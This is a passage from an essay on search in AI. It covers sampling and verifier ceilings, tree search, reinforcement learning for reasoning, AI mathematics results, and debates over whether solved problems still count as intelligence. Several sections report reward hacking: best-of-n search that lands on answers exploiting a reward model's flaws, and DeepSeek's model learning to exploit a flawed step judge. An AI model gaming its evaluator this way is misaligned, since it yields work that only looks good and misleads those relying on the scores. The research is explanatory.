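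This mixture of easy and hard problems also explains why coverage can keep rising slowly over so many attempts. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the chance of failure on any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average failure rate across problems falls much more slowly, as a power law. After *n* attempts, the unsolved problems are roughly those on which *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is below 1/*n*. For example, if the share of problems with *p* below *x* is proportional to the square root of *x*, halving the number of unsolved problems takes four times as many attempts.

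ARC, by Chollet, is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule for transforming coloured grids from about three examples. Some systems had a language model write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle and tested them on the examples. Ferré (2025), in *MADIL*, likens this to brute force and objects that efficiency is an important part of intelligence.

The complaint about cost is fair, but these systems do not search blindly. Choosing among 4,000 programs supplies at most 12 bits of information, far too few to find a working program among random strings of symbols, so the language model must have supplied the rest. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, came closer to brute force. It searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles. Ferré notes that such searches often stop at three or four operations because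 the number of combinations grows so quickly.

### When the test makes mistakes

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, but a system that has to submit one answer must also pick out a right one. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 attempts on MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. They also tried choosing the most common answer, or the one rated highest by a reward model, a network trained to score answers. Over the same increase in attempts, the largest improvement in accuracy with these methods was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

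Suppose that a verifier accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability *f*, and that the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. Let *a* = τ*p* be the chance that an answer is both right and accepted, and let *s* = τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*) be the chance that the verifier accepts it at all. Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a right answer is

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right)$$

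The expression in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as *n* grows. The fraction *a*/*s* is the share of accepted answers that are right. It does not depend on *n*, so more attempts cannot raise the chance of returning a right answer above *a*/*s*.

The ceiling is lower on harder problems. Suppose a verifier accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If 10 per cent of the model's answers are right, the ceiling is 67 per cent. If 1 per cent are right, it is 15 per cent, and if 0.1 per cent are right, it is below 2 per cent, because the wrong answers that the verifier accepts far outnumber the right ones. Only a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer has a ceiling of 100 per cent at every level of difficulty.

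Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such ceilings in programming. They had models write many programs for each task, kept those that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and ran a much more thorough set of tests on them. A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs failed the thorough tests. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts when submitting a program with a hidden bug does harm. Even if the attempts required no compute, the best number was often below ten, and for weak models it could be zero.

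Adding judges may not help either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A majority vote is more likely than a single judge to accept such answers. Voting lowered the ceiling on that set, but not on a set of science questions.

With a verifier that gives scores, more attempts can even make the result worse. Suppose that 30 per cent of a model's answers are right, and that one answer in 1,000 is wrong but contains something that the verifier scores above everything else. Otherwise, right answers always score higher than wrong ones. Best-of-*n* succeeds if it draws at least one right answer and none of the misleading ones, which has probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.699ⁿ:

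| Draws | Chance of choosing a right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 16 | 98% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

A short search rarely comes across the flaw in the test, but a long one almost always does.

Real reward models show the same rise and fall. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used one to choose among answers from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On school-level word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 answers to choose from. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent.

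Their remedy is to penalise unusual answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unlike the ones the reward model can judge, so they subtracted the error from the score. This kept accuracy on the word problems at 81.1 per cent with 512 draws. On the mixed tasks and on competition mathematics, choosing by the prediction error alone worked better still, so the reward model's scores were evidently unreliable there.

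In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the scores, the true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once as *n* grows. Developers can therefore use a sample of answers whose true quality they know to find the *n* at which quality peaks, and go no higher.

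### Testing unfinished answers

Best-of-*n* tests only complete answers, so, like a safe whose dials do not click, it gives no sign of which parts are right. Suppose an argument has ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. A complete argument is then right once in 10 billion attempts. With a reliable test after every step, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in all. Picking out a correct step ten times supplies about 33 bits of selection, while choosing one of 100 complete arguments would supply at most 6.6.

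Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a search of this kind in *Tree of Thoughts*, citing Newell, Shaw and Simon's account of problem solving as their inspiration. One task was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Their program asked GPT-4 to propose possible first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. For each result, it asked GPT-4 three times whether 24 could still be reached, and GPT-4 could answer "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It then continued from the five most promising results.

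On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning in one go and 74 per cent with the tree search. The tree search still solved 45 per cent when it kept only the best result at each step. About 60 per cent of the attempts without search had already gone wrong in the first step. Even with 100 of these attempts at each game, GPT-4 solved only 49 per cent of the games at least once.

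A simple program can solve the Game of 24 without a language model. There are at most 36 × 18 × 6, or 3,888, sequences of three operations, and the program can try them all in a fraction of a second. The experiment is interesting because GPT-4 judged unfinished solutions well enough to guide a search, although it rarely found a complete solution by itself.

Sharon describes Tree of Thoughts and its successors in the terms of classical search. A state is the text written so far, the model proposes the next states, and a heuristic estimates how promising each one is. When the systems in Sharon's survey use a heuristic, a model estimates it, usually as a chance of success rather than a distance to the goal. None of them calculates it from the rules of the problem, as one can for the eight-puzzle. Sharon notes that two systems run A* over a model's reasoning steps, but without A*'s guarantee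 of finding a shortest path.

Tree search helps most when a program can check the final result. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports typical gains of 10 to 40 per cent over greedy choice in mathematics and programming, where such checks are available.

### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search

AlphaZero's combination of tree search and learning was an obvious approach to reasoning in text. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried it while developing its reasoning model R1, and an appendix to its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains why the attempt failed. The researchers had the model mark the separate steps of its reasoning and ran a Monte Carlo tree search over them, guided by a value model that estimated how promising each unfinished answer was. They then trained both models on the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

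Text offers exponentially more continuations than chess, so the researchers limited how many the search could explore from each point. The search then tended to get stuck on answers that were only locally good. The researchers also could not train a value model accurate enough for the system to keep improving.

The second difficulty seems more fundamental. A language model gives nearly all possible next tokens a negligible probability, so it can narrow the search much as AlphaGo's policy network did, but judging an unfinished argument is harder. In a related experiment, DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step of general reasoning and to decide whether a step was correct. A model trained to judge the steps also had flaws that the reasoning model learned to exploit.

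The report adds that tree search can still improve answers if a good value model already exists, and that its failures do not rule out the approach. *DeepSearch* (2025) has since proposed bringing Monte Carlo tree search back into the training of reasoning models.

### Moving search into the generator

DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method. For each question, the model draws a group of answers, and a program checks whether each final answer is right. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to make the right answers likelier and the wrong ones less likely. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the weight of each answer in this adjustment, leaving out a small constant, as

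$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its weight is 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

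Best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning both begin by drawing and checking many answers. Best-of-*n* uses the results for one question and then discards them, while reinforcement learning uses them to improve the generator, so that later questions need fewer draws. DeepSeek also reused good answers more directly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a stage in which DeepSeek had the model generate many candidates and then trained it on the best of them, together with other material, about 800,000 examples in all.

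R1 learned to check its steps, go back and try alternatives within a single long answer, which moved some of the search into the text. On mathematics contests from 2024, it solved 61.8 per cent of the problems and wrote 8,793 tokens per problem on average, while GPT-4o solved 24.7 per cent and wrote 711.

On AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, voting among 64 short answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent, while R1 scored 79.8 per cent with single long answers. Within a long answer, the model can use what it learned from an earlier mistake, which it cannot do across independent answers. R1 still gained from repeated attempts, solving 90 per cent of the problems at least once in 64 tries.

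A model can also learn from a classical search algorithm. Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, trained small Llama models on records of A* searching for logical proofs, then improved them further with reinforcement learning. On one test set, a 3-billion-parameter model went from almost no correct proofs to as many as 93.5 per cent. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 79.6 per cent with only examples in its prompt and no special training for the task.

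### New abilities or likelier answers?

Reinforcement learning of this kind can reward only answers the model has already produced. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether such training teaches a model anything new. They compared models before and after training by their pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts.

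The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points after 128 attempts. Another trained model started nearly 30 points ahead but lost its lead as the number of attempts grew.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time before training. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate with one attempt at each problem rises from 5 to 45 per cent. With 100 attempts at each, the original model's average is over 99 per cent, while the trained model's cannot exceed 50 per cent.

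The original models sometimes reached correct answers through sound reasoning, not just lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind an original model's correct answers to 25 word problems it rarely solved, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of the problems. They also found that the original models already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' arguments. They concluded that the training added no new solutions but made those the original models could already produce more likely, whereas learning from a stronger model's answers did add some new ones.

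Cai and colleagues replied with a method for problems on which every attempt fails. They sampled 256 answers to each problem to find the problems at the edge of a model's ability, and had a stronger model write out reasoning for 20 of these. They then trained the original model briefly on that reasoning before applying reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the original models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by half a point. Because the method uses a stronger model's reasoning, the result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' conclusion. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve.

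Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so in principle it can already produce any proof. Yue and colleagues accept that even randomly chosen tokens would produce a right answer given enough attempts, and they base their case on realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. But on Newell and Simon's account, a system shows intelligence by generating solutions early, so making right answers more likely is a gain in intelligence even if the original model would have found them eventually. AlphaGo Zero's training also consisted of making good moves more likely, starting from a network that could already have played any of them by chance.

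The loss of rare solutions is a more serious finding, because a trained model may never solve some problems that the original solved occasionally. Open problems in mathematics are likely to need unusual ideas of this kind. But the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had at most 32 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026.

### Searching for mathematics

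Mathematics is the strongest case for search with language models because a program can check a formal proof. Stroebl and colleagues call a proof checker an oracle verifier, which never accepts a wrong answer. This makes *f* 0 in Iyengar's formula, so the ceiling is 100 per cent however hard the problem is. The main remaining danger is that somebody has translated the theorem into the checker's language incorrectly, so the program proves a different statement. A checker can also confirm intermediate results one at a time, though this doesn't show whether a true result will be useful.

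The widest of these searches in 2026 produced OpenAI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Their combined time equals about a century of continuous work by a single agent.

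The number of agents explains little of the success. If they had been 10,000 independent attempts, choosing the best would have added at most 13.3 bits of selection. Most of the selection must have come from the models and from tests or shared results along the way. Some may also have come from people. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects how to judge the search as well as who deserves credit, because knowing which method to try can remove most of the work.

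OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 look more like the product of a well-aimed generator. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch reported that the 722 manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, about 9 per cent of those tried. A single prompt can still lead to a long search, because a model may reject many approaches before it answers. Selecting 372 of about 4,000 problems adds only about 3.4 bits of selection.

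The checking was less uniform than for Navier–Stokes. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Human readers have to check the rest, and they can make mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

The search for elliptic curves of high rank is closer to wide search with a human-designed generator. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Given two solutions in fractions, one can usually calculate a third. The rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others in this way, apart from a finite number of special ones. Curves of high rank are hard to find, but a record is easy to check because 32 independent solutions prove that the rank is at least 32.

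Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. The record had risen by only one between 2006 and 2024, so a gain of three in a few months is a considerable success for search. Quanta Magazine's November article on the race had the headline "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits", which is fair if the test is whether AI can replace Elkies's technique with a better idea.

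Mathematicians would most like to know whether ranks have an upper limit, but more searching of this kind cannot settle this. Each record shows only that any limit is at least that high. No finite list of curves can prove that there is no limit, and if there is one, the searches will stop finding new records without revealing the reason.

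## Why solved problems stop looking intelligent

Quanta's headline presented a series of new records as a sign of AI's limits. Researchers have complained about such judgments since the 1970s, and Turing offered an explanation in 1948.

In *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing described intelligence as an emotional concept. He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. We are not tempted to call it intelligent if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if we see little underlying plan in it. Two people may therefore disagree about the same machine because one of them has found out its rules.

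Turing suggested an experiment in which an operator works through a set of chess rules on paper. A weak player in another room plays against either this "paper machine" or another weak player, and may find it hard to tell which. The operator can easily tell, because the operator looks up every move in the rules. Turing said he had tried a version of this experiment.

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky similarly thought that "intelligence" meant little more than the performances we "happen to respect, but do not understand". He compared this with mathematics, where a theorem can seem trivial once we really understand its proof. He could not find the intelligence in any one part of a program, because the main routines only call other routines, which carry out trivial operations. But he warned against concluding that machines cannot think, since people might also seem less mysterious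 if we understood how they worked.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's definition requires the search space to look immense "a priori (to observers)". Because the space is judged before the problem is solved, Dendral still counts as intelligent even though its problem looks easy afterwards. But the definition does not specify whose view matters when some observers, like the locksmith who knows that the safe clicks, are better informed than others.

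### The AI effect

The AI effect is the habit of withdrawing the word "intelligent" once a machine succeeds. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in 1979 that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a "chorus of critics" said that it wasn't thinking. *Quote* (O'Toole, 2024), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, gives fifteen versions of the complaint, the earliest from 1971.

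These sayings give different reasons why people stop calling a program intelligent. In some, people stop because the program works, in others because it is useful, and in others because they understand it. Only the last of these is Turing's explanation.

The best-known version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", is a misquotation. Douglas Hofstadter attributed it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Tesler writes in *CV*, a page on his website, that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" in about 1970. His remark was about human pride rather than AI research. He meant that people who define humanity partly by its intelligence will find another name for anything a machine or an animal can do.

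Bertrand Meyer is the only known witness to John McCarthy's version, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". In his 2011 obituary, *John McCarthy*, Meyer reports having heard McCarthy say it. O'Toole found no earlier attribution. Meyer's example is garbage collection, the automatic recovery of memory that a program no longer needs. It was once advanced AI and is now a routine part of phone software.

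Garbage collection could lose the AI label without anyone changing their mind about intelligence. Richard Korf (1997) explains in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* that when a branch of AI succeeds, its researchers start their own conferences and journals and stop thinking of themselves as AI researchers. This leaves AI with its failures and its unproven new branches. Korf's main example was expert systems, which he considered by far the most important practical application of AI, although the people who built them no longer thought of their work as AI.

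### Moving the standard or learning about the task

Other critics do mean that the solved problem took no intelligence. They may be raising the standard to reserve intelligence for people, or they may have learned from the solution that the task can be done without the abilities they thought it required.

Experiments offer evidence that people move the standard. In 2023 the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin reported that people who had just read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. McCorduck blames a generation of Western intellectuals "who took their identity mainly from their intelligence", and says the main issue is how society, rather than science, defines thinking.

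But people also learn from solutions. Hao Wang's program showed that the theorems of *Principia* could be proved without the guesswork that the Logic Theorist had used. Anyone who then thought less of the Logic Theorist's achievement had learned something about logic. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* suggests taking a similar view of AI in general, and marvelling at how much machines achieve "without any genuine intelligence".

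One way to tell the two apart is to check whether critics stated their standard before the machine succeeded. Another is to see whether they apply the new estimate to people. If chess requires less intelligence than we thought, a grandmaster's skill is also weaker evidence of intelligence.

### The reception of Deep Blue

Shannon predicted in 1950 that a good chess program would force people either to accept that machines can think or to "further restrict" what they mean by thinking. People reacted in both ways to Deep Blue's matches against Kasparov in 1996 and 1997.

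In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that only a program with general intelligence could beat everyone at chess, and that such a program might get bored and prefer to discuss poetry. In February 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, he told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said that one could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. Hofstadter kept the same standard for what counts as thought, and gave up his belief that chess required it when his prediction failed.

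Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. We call something flying because of the result, regardless of the method. Hofstadter and McDermott disagreed about whether thinking works the same way, so the analogy cannot settle the matter.

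McDermott called Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent. He agreed that it was too narrow to deserve much credit, since it could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won, but he rejected the complaint that it only searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. A grandmaster may choose a move by unconsciously comparing the position with 10,000 others, and we call this insight because the right position just seems to occur to the player. If a computer did the same, we would see it laboriously checking all 10,000.

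His argument works against anyone who thinks a process made of simple steps cannot be intelligent, but McCarthy had a different objection. In *AI as Sport*, a review published a month after the match, McCarthy (1997) complained that Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player. He took this as a measure of how little researchers understood about intelligence. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing.

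McCarthy said the programs lacked the human ability to divide a position into parts. People often analyse the king's side and the queen's side, for example, somewhat separately. He thought that on a board of 8 by 32 squares people would play almost as well as on a normal one, but the programs could not search deeply. He suggested tournaments with strict limits on computing, such as one second per move on identical machines.

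Before Kasparov lost, McCarthy (1989) had already made the same complaint about Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, when it first beat a grandmaster. Bolter (1984) reported that AI programmers considered chess "too mechanical and specialized". McCarthy's objection to Deep Blue was compatible with his remark about AI losing its name, because he criticised the machine as poor science but did not deny that it was AI.

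Kasparov's opinion of Deep Blue changed as he learned more about it. In 1996 he wrote in Time magazine that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence when the machine gave up a pawn for no immediate gain. He then learned that it had calculated far enough ahead to determine that it would win the pawn back. He wondered whether a move that he would have made himself was still intelligent if the machine had made it for entirely different reasons.

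In Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue, according to the Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*, one of the machine's sacrifices looked so much like human desperation that he suspected human interference rather than humanlike ingenuity in the machine. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, later told the writer Nate Silver that another puzzling move, in the first game, came from a bug that had made the machine choose at random. In 2010 Kasparov wrote in the New York Review of Books that Deep Blue was intelligent only "the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent".

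This is what Turing's account would predict, but Kasparov also had good reason to change his mind. Giving up a pawn without an obvious return suggests good judgement when a person does it. Once Kasparov knew about the calculation, the move was no longer evidence of judgement. He also applied the lesson to people, including himself, and wrote that it was wrong to treat excellence at chess as a symbol of general intelligence. In 2018, however, he wrote admiringly in *Science* about AlphaZero, which examined far fewer positions, and compared its style to his own.

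IBM itself said on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf thought IBM had confused AI with the imitation of human thought and was also avoiding a name with a bad reputation. He argued that alpha-beta search with an evaluation function deserves to be called AI if any technique does. Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, wrote in 2002 that the machine was a finely made tool that behaved intelligently in a limited domain but was not itself intelligent.

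People also disagreed about whether Deep Blue had won by brute force. Peterson (1997) quotes the chess programmer Hans Berliner as saying, "Brute force is a practical way of doing things." Simon and Seirawan (1997), in *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, credited chess knowledge with most of Deep Blue's improvement since 1996. They put its effective branching factor at four or five, so doubling its speed between the matches let it search only about half a level deeper, yet grandmasters, including Kasparov, noticed a difference in how it played. The Spokesman-Review reported a similar argument in 1996, that Deep Blue was a thinker because it could recognise and discard useless possibilities.

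On the whole, the specialists seem to have revised their view of chess more than their standard for intelligence. Hofstadter admitted that his prediction had been wrong, and McCarthy had stated his standard years earlier. But they had learned only that a machine could play chess without general intelligence. This does not show that Deep Blue had no intelligence at all, which is what Kasparov's comparison to an alarm clock suggests.

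### How chess shaped the field

Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, argues that researchers' choice of chess as a test directed AI towards deep tree search. Chess had prestige, a standard notation, a huge stock of recorded games and an established culture of tournaments. Minimax was easy to program, and one chess program of 1976 fitted into 1,024 bytes. Programmers could experiment with the evaluation function without breaking the rest of the program, and faster computers made the programs stronger. This steady, measurable progress was valuable in a field where researchers often failed to keep their promises.

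Ensmenger compares this with genetics, where choosing to study the fruit fly favoured research on how traits are inherited over research on how embryos develop. He writes that "computers got much better at chess, but increasingly no one much cared", and he thinks that computer chess, unlike the fruit fly, produced little fundamental theory.

His account of computer chess is convincing, except that he tends to equate minimax with examining every move. Selective programs such as Mac Hack also used minimax, and the decisive change came when Slate and Atkin stopped discarding moves in 1973. His claim that this kind of search came to dominate AI as a whole is weaker, because thousands of expert systems in the following decade relied on stored knowledge. Funders were not always keen on chess either. McCarthy recalls telling a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, how a student's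 chess program could help with recognising complex patterns in general. The manager asked that the student not acknowledge DARPA's support.

Ensmenger suggests that choosing another game, particularly Go, might have taken AI in a different direction. The later history of Go supports him, since trained networks succeeded there after examining every move had failed. It also counts against McCarthy's claim that dividing the board into parts was "absolutely necessary for Go", because nobody programmed AlphaGo to do this.

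### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s, critics used the combinatorial explosion as an argument against the whole field. Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI and published his report in 1973. Lighthill wrote that most people in the field were disappointed with the results of the past 25 years, and that a general cause was their failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. Programs that worked on small problems failed when the number of facts grew.

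This was unfair as a description of what researchers knew. Newell, Shaw and Simon had based their case for heuristics on the combinatorial explosion in 1957, and Minsky had discussed it at length in 1961. The criticism was better founded when applied to researchers' optimism, because many had expected general heuristics to control the explosion in large problems too.

Lighthill also pointed out that the successful programs depended on detailed human knowledge of a particular problem. He counted this against the field, since people had supplied the knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum later made much the same observation, which they called the knowledge principle, and counted it among AI's main discoveries.

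He divided AI into advanced automation, the computer-based study of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mainly of building robots. He saw value in the first two, and expected the first to merge with engineering and the second with psychology and biology, but he thought the bridge had failed. This division credits the successes to other fields and leaves AI with the disappointments, an effect Korf later complained about.

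McCarthy made this point in a 1974 review of the Lighthill report. He objected that Lighthill's categories left out AI's main business, which was to study problem solving in its own right, apart from any application and from how brains do it. But he agreed that the field had faults. He wrote that too many papers had the "Look, Ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody gets a computer to do something new and reports it without studying the mechanisms. He made much the same criticism 23 years later in his complaint about racing fruit flies.

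Meyer blames the Lighthill report for AI's fall into disrepute in the late 1970s and 1980s. AI research in Britain did shrink to a few universities, and substantial government money returned only with the Alvey computing programme in 1983. But in a 2020 study, the historian Jon Agar found that the Science Research Council had given Lighthill early guidance, so the report may partly have reflected doubts the council already had. In the United States, pressure on funding began before the report. A 1969 law required military research money to fund projects with a direct military purpose, and in the mid-1970s DARPA ended a large speech-understanding programme.

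### "Brute force" and AI mathematics

The same argument has returned with AI's successes in mathematics. In December 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao proposed the term "artificial general cleverness" for the ability to solve many kinds of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means, which might include brute-force computation. He did not consider this true intelligence. He compared the disappointment people may feel to that of learning how a magic trick works, which is very close to what Turing wrote in 1948. Tao was describing the tools of 2025, before the major results of autumn 2026.

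Another mathematician, Ken Ono, had reacted differently a few months earlier. At a meeting in May 2025 he gave OpenAI's o4-mini a hard problem in number theory and watched it work. It looked up the relevant literature, tried a simpler version of the problem to learn from it, and then solved the original. Ono told Scientific American that this is what a scientist does. Seeing the method made him more impressed, so Turing's generalisation has exceptions. Learning how a machine works lowers our opinion of it mainly when the method is cruder than we had assumed.

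In a 2026 remark about the elliptic-curve seeds, John D. Cook extended the term "brute force" to proposing hypotheses, and so to almost any search. People now use it both for trying every possibility and for using a great deal of computing. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem did only the second, since no number of agents could try every possible proof. Calling their work brute force is therefore a fair description of how much computing it used, but it doesn't explain how they found the proof.

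Some critics reject the term "artificial intelligence" whatever the machines achieve. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that it refers to any coherent set of technologies, present or near-future. Bender was criticising claims about language models well before their successes in mathematics, so this is not an example of the AI effect. By contrast, Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* applies the old adage that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet to current models, and finds that it is getting harder to name things a child can do that they cannot.

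Deep Blue's builders could explain in detail how it chose a move, apart from the occasional bug, but nobody can yet explain in similar detail how a language model comes up with the idea for a proof. People who dismiss such a model because it only predicts the next token are describing one small step of the process. As McDermott argued about Deep Blue, the steps would look just as blind in a truly intelligent machine.
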